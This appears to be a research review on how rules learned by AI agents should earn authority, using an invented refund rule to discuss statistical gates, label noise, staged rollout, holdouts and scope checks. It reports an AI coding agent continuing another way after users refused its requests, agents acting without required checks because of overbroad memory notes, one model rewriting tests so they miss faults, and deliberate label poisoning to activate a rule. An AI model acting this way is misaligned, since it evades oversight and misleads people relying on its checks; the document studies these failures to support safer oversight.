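$$\delta_k = \frac{0.05}{k(k+1)}.$$

The first candidate would need 71 clean cases and the 200th would need 265. *SGM* (2025) proposes a statistical test for AI systems that modify themselves. It uses a total budget of this kind to limit the chance of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, also uses a shrinking schedule. He guards against even a single mistake because he treats an accepted change as irreversible.

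That reason is weaker for a refund rule, because the shop can demote the rule and a wrong refund is small. For such rules, I expect 58 new cases to be a better compromise than a requirement that keeps rising. A budget makes more sense for rules that control payments or confidential files.

### Is the best candidate better than the current policy?

Some systems choose the candidate with the highest score instead of testing each one against a threshold. This can easily favour a change that does nothing. Suppose four new rules are as good as the current policy, so their scores differ only by luck. If there are no ties, the current policy will score highest only one time in five, so the best new rule will appear to beat it 80% of the time.

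In *From Agent Failures to Text Policies*, Ray and Goyal (2026) tested whether agents could learn useful rules from playing text games. They used two small language models with fixed weights. After some training games, a model read the record of those games and proposed a rule of at most 80 words. Ray and Goyal used separate development games to decide whether to keep the rule, and new games to measure its effect.

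They first checked that the models could follow good rules at all. On a benchmark with eight types of game, human-written rules raised the success rate from 15.63% to 20.63%. The 95% interval for the gain was 1.88 to 9.38 percentage points. People also matched the rules to the types of game, which made the task easier than it would be for an agent working alone.

The rules that the models learned did not produce a reliable gain:

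| Source of the learned rules | Change compared with the original instructions, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed records of each step | −1.88 | −5.62 to 1.88 |
| Comparisons of two actions from the same situation | −1.25 | −3.75 to 0.00 |
| GEPA, an existing method that rewrites instructions over several rounds | +1.25 | −3.13 to 5.63 |

Part of the problem was that many of the proposed rules were poor. Ray and Goyal read 32 learned rules and judged only seven to be sound strategies that a model could carry out. They judged nine too vague to help and the other 16 wrong, malformed or tied to details of one game. One rule told the agent to take a coin when a south door was open, even if there was no coin in sight. The exact counts are uncertain because only one person sorted the rules, and that person knew where each rule came from.

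Selection was the other problem. In the original study, the models proposed four rules for each of six combinations of model and benchmark. The best rule in each set of four replaced the current instructions only if it scored at least 0.001 higher on the development games. Three of the 24 rules passed, and none of the six combinations showed a clear gain on new games. Three is fewer than expected from the 80% figure, perhaps because many of the candidates were worse than the current instructions.

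The researchers then compared actions from the same situation and fixed a new selection rule in advance. The models proposed seven valid rules, and the selection step tested each on eight development games and accepted three. One accepted rule reduced successes in 20 new games from five to one, while a rejected rule raised them from one to two. Ray and Goyal count these as one harmful rule accepted and one helpful rule rejected. The first result is a reasonable cause for concern, but a single extra success is little evidence that the rejected rule helped.

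Requiring a bigger improvement can exclude useful rules. In a separate test with programs that already contained routines for following the rules, Ray and Goyal raised the required gain in score from 0.001 to 0.20. The number of accepted rules fell from ten out of ten to six, and the success rate fell from 56.7% to 46.2%. They reused development data for this analysis, so it doesn't establish which threshold is best.

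A better procedure is to use the scores only to choose a candidate, then compare that candidate with the current policy on new cases. Running both on the same cases makes the comparison more precise, since neither gets an easier set. For a refund rule, the current policy is the staff's decisions, which the shadow log already contains.

### Checking after every case

A system that keeps counts can easily check its activation threshold after each new case, but this gives a bad rule extra chances to pass. A rule with a 10% error rate that fails to get 13 clean cases at the start can still pass the median gate later, with 32 supports and one contradiction or 51 supports and two. These extra chances raise its probability of passing at some point from 25% to about 33%, so about 66 out of 200 such rules would pass instead of 51.

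The strict gate is less vulnerable to very bad rules. Even with checks after every case, a rule with a 10% error rate has only about a 0.3% chance of ever passing. Repeated checking helps a rule close to the 5% limit more. A rule with a true error rate of exactly 5% has about a 5% chance of a clean record after 58 cases, but it would almost certainly pass if the shop kept checking forever, because a long enough series will at some point include enough good luck.

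A Bayesian posterior depends only on the cases, so an analysis can ignore how often someone checked them if the prior accurately describes the rules the assistant tends to propose. But if most of its proposals are bad and the shop uses a uniform prior, repeated checks will activate more bad rules than the gate's percentages imply. Nguyen and colleagues state that their calculation applies to one fixed round and gives no guarantee over a system's whole run, or for the round in which a rule first becomes active.

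A sequential test allows a check after every case without losing its guarantee. One kind works like a series of bets, and *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) uses it to decide whether a changed agent is better than the existing one. Both agents attempt the same tasks, and the test ignores tasks that both get right or both get wrong. It starts with an imaginary $1. With the paper's usual settings, the money grows by half whenever only the changed agent is right and shrinks by half whenever only the existing one is. The system accepts the change if the money reaches $20, which takes eight wins with no losses, or ten with one loss.

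If the new version is no better, betting on it is at best a fair game. A player who starts a fair game with $1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, however long they play. This result is called Ville's inequality. If a change is accepted only when the total reaches $20, the probability of accepting a useless one is at most 5%, even if someone checks the total after every task.

The same idea can test a single rule's error rate. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) uses a betting test for errors among the cases on which a language model chooses to act. For the refund rule, the shop would bet against the claim that the error rate is at least 5%. If $E$ is the money so far and $\lambda$ the size of the bet, then each new case changes the total as follows:

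$$E \leftarrow \begin{cases} E\,(1+0.05\lambda) & \text{if the case supports the rule,} \\ E\,(1-0.95\lambda) & \text{if it contradicts the rule.} \end{cases}$$

At an error rate of exactly 5%, the average change is zero, and at higher rates the shop loses money on average. The rule passes if $E$ reaches 20. With $\lambda = 0.5$, each support multiplies the total by 1.025 and each contradiction by 0.525. This is how the requirements compare with those of the Beta gate:

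| Contradictions | Supports for the Beta gate at 95% | Supports for the betting test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58 | 122 |
| 1 | 91 | 148 |
| 2 | 121 | 174 |

The extra cases are needed because the test allows checking at any time. A bigger bet reduces the number of cases needed for a clean record. At the maximum bet, 59 clean cases are enough, but a single contradiction loses everything. The method in *Conformal Selective Acting* adjusts the bet using earlier results, which is allowed as long as the system sets the bet before it sees the next case.

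A confidence sequence gives similar protection as a range. With a 95% confidence sequence, there is a 95% chance that all its intervals contain the true error rate, however many checks are made, while an ordinary 95% interval offers that chance only for one planned check. The sequence's intervals are wider as a result. A shop that wants neither method could decide in advance to check only once, for example after 28 days in shadow mode.

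Related cases are still a problem for sequential tests. The betting test assumes that a bad rule has at least a 5% chance of error on every case, given what came before. If nearly all errors occur during occasional waves of fraud, a bad rule can pass in a month without one.

The experiments in *PACE* show that a poor acceptance rule can let through many changes that don't help. ZayxShawn let small language models revise their instructions and compared the betting test with a simpler method, which kept every change that improved the score on 40 reused problems. When no large improvement was available, the simpler method accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, but 72% to 100% of them showed no gain when later checked on other problems. The betting test accepted fewer than one change per run. The simpler method also reduced the smallest model's accuracy by 4.9 percentage points.

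When the experiment included one large improvement, the betting test accepted only that one. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of problems did the same, so most of the benefit may have come from requiring proper evidence rather than from the betting test in particular. With a smaller improvement, the betting test gained 14 points and the simple method gained 18, because a cautious test sometimes rejects useful changes. ZayxShawn tested one family of small models and ran each experiment only three or five times.

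The 5% limit also applies to each candidate separately, so a system that tries 200 useless changes may accept up to ten on average. And avoiding useless changes doesn't necessarily make the final system better. When Hu and Tang compared several acceptance rules over whole runs, none beat keeping every change with a higher score. A developer should therefore use a sequential test mainly to avoid giving authority to unsupported rules, and not count on it to improve accuracy.

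### Wrong labels

If some of the labels are wrong, a good rule can fail for the same reason that a bad one passes. Let $q$ be the rule's true error rate and $\rho$ the share of labels that are randomly flipped. The expected share of contradictions is

$$q(1-\rho) + (1-q)\rho = \rho + q(1-2\rho).$$

If 10% of labels are flipped, a perfect rule will show 10% contradictions, and its log will look exactly like that of a rule with a 10% error rate and perfect labels. It has the same 33% chance as before of passing a 5% gate early on by luck, but as cases accumulate, its estimated error rate will settle near 10% and it will fail the gate and lose its authority.

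VEPA nevertheless performed well when Nguyen and colleagues flipped 10% of the feedback labels. Its final F1 was about 0.81, compared with 0.77 for AGrail and 0.76 for LiSA, the other two adaptive guardrails. The researchers credit VEPA's formal checks and evidence gate with filtering out unreliable updates, but the calculation above suggests the gate should also have blocked many good rules.

One likely explanation is that the test scored only events that VEPA's active rules covered, so blocking a good rule at the gate would have reduced coverage without lowering F1. Many rules may also have had too few cases for the flipped labels to matter yet. Or the language model may have rewritten conditions to exclude cases with wrong labels. That would have improved the counts, because VEPA scores rewritten rules on old cases. These explanations are inferences, and the published results don't show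 which of them apply.

VEPA also did well with fewer labels:

| Share of events with feedback | VEPA's F1 | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| 25% | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| 50% | 0.86 | 0.80 |

Labeling 5% of the 3,293 events gives only about 165 labels, enough for about 12 rules with 13 separate cases each. The scores also appear to include only covered events, since the 0.86 matches the result from the covered-event test. They therefore support the claim that the active rules were accurate more than the claim that a few labels can produce a guardrail with wide coverage.

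The simplest way to reduce label noise is to have two people label each case independently and count only the cases on which they agree. If each is wrong 10% of the time at random, they will agree on 82% of cases, and 1.2% of those labels will be wrong. A perfect rule would then easily pass the 5% gate. This method doubles the labelling work and doesn't help if both people tend to make the same mistakes.

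If the shop knows the noise rate, it can instead rearrange the formula to correct the estimate. With 10% noise, 14% contradictions would mean a true error rate of 5%. But if the noise rate were really 8%, the true error rate would be about 7%, so the shop would need to measure the noise carefully. Raising the gate's limit to 14% without measuring the noise could let bad rules through.

Some wrong labels may be deliberate. Nguyen and colleagues also corrupted 10% of the observed labels, all on examples of prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. VEPA's F1 still rose from 0.68 to 0.83 over the test, only slightly above the best competing method's 0.81. An attacker who knew how the gate worked might choose labels more carefully. At VEPA's usual settings, thirteen false labels supporting the same narrow rule would activate it if no correct label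 contradicted them. Requiring support from several independent people would make this harder, because the attacker would need to control more than one source of feedback.

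## How should a rule start to act?

When the invented refund rule passes its activation threshold, the shop knows how often the rule would have agreed with the staff, but the rule hasn't yet approved a refund. Nobody has seen how customers respond to an instant refund or whether the payment system handles one correctly. If the shop switched the rule on for all 20 requests a day, any problem would affect all of those customers. The assistant could instead start by suggesting approvals, then approve a small random share of those refunds itself, then approve all of them within a cap, and only then work alone.

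### Suggesting, with a person approving

At this step, the assistant shows "approve" next to a request that meets the condition, and the staff member confirms or refuses. The shop can then learn whether the suggestion saves time and why staff refuse it, which a hidden log couldn't reveal. For example, a refusal with the note "engraved with a name" points to a missing exception in the rule.

Approvals are harder to interpret when staff can see the rule's suggestion. In shadow mode, a staff member who approved a $32 refund decided independently. If the screen already shows "approve", the same click could come from someone who checked the request or from someone who accepts every suggestion. In the invented log, staff refused ten of the 200 requests in scope. If they now accepted half of all suggestions without checking the requests, they would refuse only about five, and the rule's estimated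 median error rate would fall from 5.3% to 2.8%. The unchanged rule would then easily pass the 5% median gate it narrowly failed before. A refusal is still informative, because the staff member had to override the suggestion.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that an agent could learn its permissions from approvals, so that it stops asking about web searches if the user always approves them. That is fairly harmless for web searches, but *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons not to apply it widely. The researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and surveyed another 115. Of the survey respondents, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Salerno and colleagues also cite a figure that users of Claude Code, a coding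 agent, approve 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have deserved approval, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, but a developer would see a long run of approvals whether or not users were reviewing requests carefully. The researchers conclude that repeatedly clicking "allow" is not in itself evidence that a user wants the decision automated.

Approval may also depend on how the system asks. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks. People who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of those seven. People who had first written their own standing rules approved 66.8% of the ones they were asked about. This comparison was exploratory. It left out anyone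 whose rule had already blocked the action, which probably raised the second figure. Some of the seven actions may have been welcome, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) came close to comparing independent choices with choices made after seeing a suggestion. In the study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then estimated the same images two weeks later with predictions from a working AI model. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, because one genetic test needs at least that share of tumour cells.

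In about 7% of the assisted judgements, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong prediction. The rate among images with wrong predictions must have been higher, since the 7% is a share of all assisted judgements. The AI may not have caused all of these reversals, because experts sometimes change their minds without advice and the study had no group that repeated the task alone. The predictions improved performance overall. That may be a good reason for a hospital to use them, but it doesn't make the assisted answers independent evidence about the AI.

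The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors averaged 73.3% for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 84.9% in the group with error-free advice. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). Because both groups had access to advice, the trial measures the harm of wrong advice compared with right advice and can't show how the doctors would have done alone.

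An older radiology experiment found a much larger effect. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

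In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check suggested values for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. They caught 82% of errors such as confused digits, but only 31% of those that required an understanding of the task's definitions. The refund rule's known exceptions are of the second kind. A staff member would probably notice a refund of $320 for a $32 order, but could easily forget that the policy excludes personalised goods.

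Beck and colleagues also required half of the participants to enter the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion. These participants rejected fewer suggestions, including fewer correct ones, so their accuracy was no lower. If the shop requires a written reason for refusals but not approvals, the extra work will probably make its count of contradictions too low.

The evidence on automation bias is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks that fitted their work, while many of the nine used paid online workers with little stake in the answers. In a real-world trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, doctors who received a chatbot's assessments wrote notes that were not detectably different from those of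 doctors who didn't. That makes wholesale copying unlikely, though the assessments could still have changed individual decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

The shop can therefore measure how the suggestion affects its own staff by hiding it on a random half of the requests. If the staff approve 95% of requests without the suggestion and 99% with it, the suggestion probably accounts for the difference. Only the requests without it should then count towards the rule's support.

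### Acting on a random share

While a person has to approve each suggestion, the shop never sees the result of following the rule when that person disagrees with it. It can find out by letting the assistant approve a random 10% of the requests in scope, about two a day, without asking staff. Over 28 days this gives 56 refunds, including about three that the staff would have refused. The shop should do this only where either decision is acceptable, so it should first add the known exception for personalised goods.

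The requests must be chosen at random. If the assistant took the ones it found easiest, or staff passed on the ones they considered safe, good results might be due only to which cases were chosen. It is better to draw customers at random than individual requests, because otherwise a customer who got an instant refund on Monday might wait two days for the next one and complain about both refunds.

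A small share is good for finding malfunctions, such as paying a refund twice, but poor for measuring a modest benefit. Suppose 60% of customers order again after the staff handle their refund, and the shop hopes instant refunds will raise this to 65%. The shop would need about 800 customers with instant refunds, and nine times as many without, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At two instant refunds a day, that would take more than a year. If the assistant handled half of the requests, the same test would take about five months, but any error would affect more customers in the meantime.

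### Acting within a cap

Applying the rule to a random share of requests also hides how people adapt to it. A fraudster can't count on an instant refund that happens one time in ten. Once every refund under $20 is instant, customers may notice, tell others or split a large order into small ones, and staff may stop looking at small refunds. These effects appear only when the rule acts predictably, so the shop should now let it handle every request within fixed limits.

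Suppose the cap is ten refunds a day of less than $20 each. The rule can then cost the shop less than $200 a day. The payment system should enforce the cap, because a fault in the assistant could affect any cap it enforces itself. Requests beyond the cap go to the staff.

The cap also limits what the shop can learn. Good results below $20 may not hold at $45, where cheating pays better. If the assistant always takes the first ten requests of the day, the evidence will come mostly from the morning.

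*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) helps decide what belongs under a cap by classifying actions by how much damage they could do and whether someone can undo them. The system blocks forbidden actions first, then allows low-risk ones, and sends everything else to a person. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* adds a middle tier in which the agent acts and sends a notification that the user can read later. For the refund rule, notifying the staff would work well if the shop holds each payment for a day, since the staff could still cancel the payment.

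### Acting alone, with a tested way back

When the shop removes the cap, it learns how the rule performs at full volume and on larger sums. It also needs to know that it can stop the rule. A fallback is whatever takes over when the rule is off, which here is the staff. A rollback undoes actions the rule has already taken. Switching the rule off sends new requests to the staff but doesn't reverse refunds already issued.

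The shop can test both on an ordinary day. A manager switches the rule off at noon and checks that new requests reach the staff, that none disappear between the two systems, and that the payment system cancels refunds still on hold. The log should list every refund the rule made that morning so that staff know what to reverse. In a survey, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that only 20% of developers logged or audited their coding agents' actions. It recommends that agents provide checkpoints and rollback for other actions as well as for code.

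Switching off a rule may not stop the behaviour. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who had refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued another way. Similarly, if the shop deletes the refund rule but leaves the assistant able to issue refunds, the assistant's language model might still issue one. The fallback should therefore also withdraw the assistant's permission to issue refunds.

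### The lost comparison

Once the rule acts alone, nobody independently decides the requests in its scope. The log still has the rule's proposal for each request but nothing to compare it with, so the shop can no longer calculate counterfactual agreement.

The shop could easily miss this, because the rule's record would seem to improve. In 30 days the assistant would approve about 600 requests, and all of them would match the rule even if the rule were wrong half the time. If the shop added them as supports to the original record of 190 supports and ten contradictions, the estimated median error rate would fall from 5.3% to 1.3%.

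Good outcomes are better evidence than the approvals, but they can also mislead. The shop may record a success when a customer orders again after an instant refund. Yet most customers in the example would have ordered again if the staff had decided, and some might have done so after a polite refusal. Before crediting the rule, the shop has to know how often customers order again when the rule doesn't decide. Wang and colleagues' game-playing agent likewise doesn't count successes that would have happened anyway as support for a rule.

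The shop can recognize some errors without a comparison, such as refunding an order that has already been refunded. These should trigger a review, but the shop shouldn't add only these errors to the old counts, because a tally that includes new failures but excludes new successes would eventually disqualify any rule.

### A random holdout and delayed outcome checks

The shop can keep a comparison by sending a random share of requests in scope to staff who don't see the proposal. The assistant logs what it would have done, as in shadow mode. At the invented cost of $1 for reading a request, the choices look like this:

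| Share held out | Independent decisions in 30 days | Cost in 30 days | Days to collect 58 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30 | $30 | 58 |
| 10% | 60 | $60 | 29 |
| 20% | 120 | $120 | 15 |

The other drawback is that these customers wait longer for their money. In return, the shop gets new evidence about how often the staff agree with the rule, and a group whose outcomes it can compare with the rule's. If 4% of customers with instant refunds never send the goods back, the shop can't tell whether that is bad until it knows the figure for the held-out customers. With a 10% holdout, small differences will again take more than a year to detect. The holdout also keeps the staff in practice in case they have to take over.

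Hiding the proposal is difficult when a rule has only one action. Staff who know that the assistant approves small, recent refunds will guess what it would have done with a $32 request, and they may realise they are looking at a test case. The shop could give the held-out requests to someone who doesn't know the rule, but a small shop may have no such person.

A holdout cannot reveal errors that the rule shares with the staff. To find those, the shop needs delayed outcome checks, in which it waits until the return period ends, then looks at what happened. Matching refunds to returned goods costs almost nothing if the order system does it. If a manager has to read the cases, a random sample of 50 at $4 each would cost $200. The sample should come from all the rule's refunds, not just those that led to a complaint.

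The larger cost comes from the delay. By the time the first month's customers start reaching their 30-day limit, the rule has made about 600 refunds, worth less than $30,000 in total. If a fifth of them were wrong and each cost $30, the shop would have lost $3,600 before the outcomes showed the problem. A holdout would show some disagreements within days if staff recognised the errors, so the shop has good reason to pay for both a holdout and outcome tracking.

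### An agent that takes over one decision at a time

Authority can also vary from one situation to the next. *Stepping Out of the Shadows* (Gassert and Althoff, 2024) describes a method for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. At each step, the learning agent and an existing controller both propose an action, and the system carries out one of them. The paper calls this "shadow mode", although some of the learner's actions do take effect.

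In one version, the agent gives a number between 0 and 1 along with its action, and takes control if the number exceeds a threshold. The other version uses a value $Q(s,a)$, the agent's estimate of the total reward that will follow if the system takes action $a$ in situation $s$:

$$a = \begin{cases} a_{\text{agent}} & \text{if } Q(s,a_{\text{agent}}) > Q(s,a_{\text{baseline}}), \\ a_{\text{baseline}} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

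Gassert and Althoff tested this on a simulated task in which a point moves across a square to a goal, usually with an obstacle in the square. The baseline heads straight for the goal and gets stuck if the obstacle is in the way. An agent trained without the baseline failed to learn the task when it was rewarded only for reaching the goal. The combined system did better than the baseline alone, even though the baseline still chose more than 90% of the actions. The agent took over mainly behind the obstacle, where the baseline gets stuck.

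This partly solves the comparison problem, because the system observes the results of both the agent's and the baseline's actions. But the agent's own estimates, rather than random selection, decide when it takes control. In the second version, those estimates start out random, so the agent acted more often early in training, when it knew least. That does no harm in a simulation, but a shop that copied the method would have an untested assistant paying refunds because it overestimated its own judgement. The researchers tested the method in five training runs on one simple task, which is too little to support their claim that it is ready for a wide variety of real systems.

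*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses "shadow mode" in the stricter sense. Some systems for language-model agents divide authority case by case, but they rely more on people's decisions than on predicted rewards. Salerno and colleagues describe one called Hedwig, which uses developers' decisions and feedback to learn when a coding agent should ask for further input. Such a system still needs some decisions that people make without seeing its suggestion, or it will learn from their habit of clicking "allow".

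## How is a rule kept to the cases it was tested on?

Once a rule has authority, the assistant applies it to every case that satisfies its condition. These cases are the rule's scope, and they can include kinds that never came up in the test. Suppose all 200 in-scope requests in the invented shop's log concerned domestic orders, because the shop hardly sold abroad at the time. The rule's condition covers only the amount and the delivery date, so if the shop starts selling more abroad, the assistant will approve a $32 refund on a foreign order, although nobody has compared the rule with a staff decision on one.

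The written scope of a rule is every case that fits its wording. The tested scope is the part of the written scope that resembles cases in the log. An activation threshold doesn't distinguish between them, because it uses only the total counts of support and contradiction. For example, if a rule covers foreign orders but the log contains none, both counts are zero for those orders, and the test gives no evidence about the rule's error rate on them.

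Untested cases matter more when they are more common. If none of 200 requests concerned a foreign order, then by the rule of three, foreign orders probably made up less than 1.5% of requests. As long as that holds, they can add at most 1.5 percentage points to the learned rule's error rate, even if it gets all of them wrong. If they grew to 30% of the requests in scope, they could add up to 30 points.

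The shop can't solve this by limiting the rule to exactly what is in the log, since no two requests are identical. Researchers who derive computer access rules from records of past use had the same problem. *Mining Attribute-Based Access Control Policies from Logs* (2014) allows rules to grant permissions that never appear in the log, because people don't use every permission they have. *The Next 700 Policy Miners* (2019) describes logs that contain barely 7% of all possible requests. It has an administrator decide how to handle groups of requests that the log represents poorly.

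The shop could similarly list the fields that might change the right answer, such as country, currency and product type, and record which values appear in the log. The assistant would then send any request with a new value in any of these fields to the staff. Choosing the fields takes judgement, because if the list included the customer's name, for example, the rule would never apply to a new customer.

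### Notes that leave out the conditions

When a language model writes a rule, it often makes the written scope too wide. Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, studied notes that agents write for themselves and load in later sessions. They write $\operatorname{sc}(H)$ for the situations in which a past interaction $H$ justifies some behaviour, and $\operatorname{sc}(m)$ for the situations that the note $m$ covers. A note is too broad if it covers any situation that the interaction doesn't justify:

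$$\operatorname{sc}(m)\setminus\operatorname{sc}(H)\neq\emptyset.$$

In one experiment, agents did small coding chores such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user told it to stop asking. The agent later wrote a note, typically that the user did not want to confirm actions and that the agent should just proceed. Of 599 such notes rated on a five-level scale, 93% were broader than the user's instruction, by about two levels on average.

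The researchers then gave the notes to agents facing simulated high-stakes tasks, such as changing where a company sends its payments. Without a note, two Claude models acted without the necessary check in less than 1% of runs. With a note, Sonnet 4.6 acted without the check in 66% to 81% of runs and Opus 4.7 in 35% to 58%, depending on the type of task.

Agents that received the full transcript of the chore, which shows exactly what the user was talking about, still acted unsafely in 10% to 60% of runs, so better wording would not have prevented all of this. The researchers designed the tasks to provoke such failures and tested mostly one family of models, so the percentages don't estimate how often this happens in ordinary use. The results are still a good reason for developers to have a program check a rule's condition instead of asking a language model whether the rule seems relevant.

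A correct procedure can also become harmful when a condition is lost. In another experiment, agents repaired outdated software tests for code that was correct. Their notes often said to update the test whenever it disagreed with the code. When the code was broken and the test was right, in 82% of runs with a note, compared with 3% without one, Sonnet 5 changed the test so that it no longer caught the fault.

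### Typed conditions and the check for conflicts

In VEPA, Nguyen and colleagues use a program to check each rule's condition. The form for each event has eight groups of fields, covering the actor, action, data, recipient, purpose, authorisation, context and tool. Each field accepts only values from a fixed list, such as "public" or "confidential" for the sensitivity of data. A condition is a list of requirements, each of which restricts a field's value to a certain set or excludes it from one. The rule applies only if the event meets all of them.

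Because the lists are finite, a program can check whether two rules could ever apply to the same event. Let $A_f(r)$ be the values of field $f$ that rule $r$ accepts, or the full list if the rule doesn't mention the field. The scopes of two rules overlap exactly when they share an accepted value in every field:

$$\operatorname{Scope}(r)\cap\operatorname{Scope}(r')\neq\emptyset \iff A_f(r)\cap A_f(r')\neq\emptyset \ \text{ for every field } f.$$

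Suppose the invented shop has a second rule that refuses refunds on personalised goods. The refund rule doesn't mention the product type, and the second rule doesn't mention the amount or the date, so they overlap in every field. A $32 engraved mug delivered 11 days ago would satisfy both. VEPA would reject this pair and show the language model the conflicting rules so that it could try again. If the refund rule excluded personalised goods, the two rules would have no product type in common and could both stay.

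This check covers every event the fields can describe, including events that have never happened, so it would catch the conflict before anyone ordered an engraved mug. It may also reject pairs of rules that overlap only in combinations that never occur in practice. It can't detect that a rule is too broad if no other rule conflicts with it. The refund rule would pass with foreign orders in its scope, because the shop has no rule about foreign orders.

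### When a field is missing

VEPA records missing information as "unknown" and treats it as an ordinary value. An unknown product type therefore fails a condition that requires "standard", but passes one that only excludes "personalised".

In the shop, this could easily undo the exception for personalised goods. If the order system failed to record the product type for a batch of engraved mugs, the assistant would approve refunds on all of them. To prevent this, the rule has to exclude both values by name:

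$$\text{product type} \notin \{\text{personalised},\ \text{unknown}\}.$$

Nguyen and colleagues tell the language model that writes the rules to exclude "unknown" where a rule should apply only to known values. By their description, their formal checks cover whether the fields, operators and values exist and whether rules conflict. A rule that failed to exclude "unknown" would therefore pass unless it conflicted with another rule. A developer could add a check that rejects any negative requirement that doesn't exclude "unknown", though this would send more incomplete records to a person.

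The language model that fills in the form can also make mistakes. If it enters "standard" for an engraved mug when it should enter "unknown", even a correctly written condition will let the request through.

### Why an edited rule loses its counts

A rule's error rate is the share of cases in its scope that it gets wrong, so changing the scope changes what the counts should measure. Suppose the shop raises the limit in the refund rule from $50 to $100. The old record has 190 supports and ten contradictions, which gives a median error rate of 5.3%, but those cases don't cover requests from $50 to $100. If the log has 100 such requests from the last 30 days and the staff approved 85, the new rule has 275 supports and 25 contradictions. Its median error rate is then 8.5%, well above the 5.3% that the old counts alone would have given.

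This is why VEPA recounts its archive after a rewrite. If the edit changes the wording but not the cases the rule covers, the recount gives the same result.

Hao, Cai and colleagues (2026) take a stricter approach in *Remembering Is Not Enough*. Their system, DiscernMem, manages rules for teams of AI agents that each have a role. It tests an edited rule on the task where the old version failed and on up to three earlier tasks. A version that passes becomes provisional, with an empty record of results. This avoids counting the cases that led to the edit, but it also discards cases that could have been useful. An operator with a complete log could use VEPA's recount to reject bad edits quickly, then require new cases before putting the edited rule into use.

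### LiSA's broad and local rules

Someone has to define VEPA's fields in advance. LiSA, which Kim and colleagues published in May 2026, works with ordinary language instead. It leaves an existing language-model guardrail unchanged and adds rules learned from the guardrail's reported mistakes.

Some of LiSA's rules are broad, such as one that allows people in confidential roles to share general or public information. The system shows a broad rule to the guardrail's language model only after the rule has passed the Beta gate, which requires at least five supports.

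A broad rule can be wrong where small details change the answer. LiSA looks for such places by grouping reported cases with similar descriptions. If a group contains both cases the guardrail should have allowed and cases it should have refused, LiSA writes local rules for that group. In one published example, people were sharing the news that a friend had attended a public lecture. Sharing this was acceptable for ordinary lectures and interfaith events but not for meetings of fringe groups with radical beliefs. LiSA wrote one local rule for allowing and one for refusing, and listed the details that separated the cases.

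VEPA would reject two rules with opposite answers for the same cases. LiSA gives both to the language model, which has to pick the one that fits. LiSA's approach works without predefined fields, but nobody can list in advance the cases where each rule will apply.

Kim and colleagues tested LiSA on three benchmarks. PrivacyLens+ and ConFaide+ cover whether sharing information is appropriate, and AgentHarm covers harmful behaviour by agents. For each of the two privacy benchmarks, they simulated ten days with 50 cases a day and tested the system on 500 separate cases. For AgentHarm, they simulated five days with 60 cases a day and used 116 test cases. Each evening, the system learned the correct labels only for the cases it had got wrong.

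They compared LiSA with the unchanged guardrail, AGrail's checklist, and two other kinds of memory. Synapse retrieves similar past cases. ReasoningBank, in the version used here, turns mistakes into general lessons but has neither local rules nor an evidence gate. With 10% of the reported labels flipped, LiSA's final F1, averaged over the benchmarks and five runs, was 0.933. The next best was ReasoningBank's, at 0.882. The table compares the results for correct labels with those for 20% flipped:

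| Method | F1 with correct labels | F1 with 20% flipped | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.917 | 0.045 |
| ReasoningBank | 0.936 | 0.857 | 0.079 |
| Synapse | 0.891 | 0.863 | 0.028 |
| AGrail | 0.857 | 0.832 | 0.025 |
| Unchanged guardrail | 0.818 | 0.818 | none |

With correct labels, removing the local rules lowered LiSA's F1 from 0.962 to 0.931, while removing the gate lowered it only to 0.959. Removing both lowered it to 0.925. However, the gate made results more consistent, reducing the standard deviation between runs from 0.025 to 0.013. Replacing the model that writes the rules with a much smaller one lowered F1 the most, to 0.915.

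The tests with flipped labels are easier than they look. The system received reports only about its mistakes, and there were only two possible answers, so a flipped label always matched the guardrail's original answer. A simple program could have found and removed every false label. Real users would also complain about correct decisions, and those complaints are harder to detect. The comparison between methods is still informative because all of them were tested with the same kind of noise.

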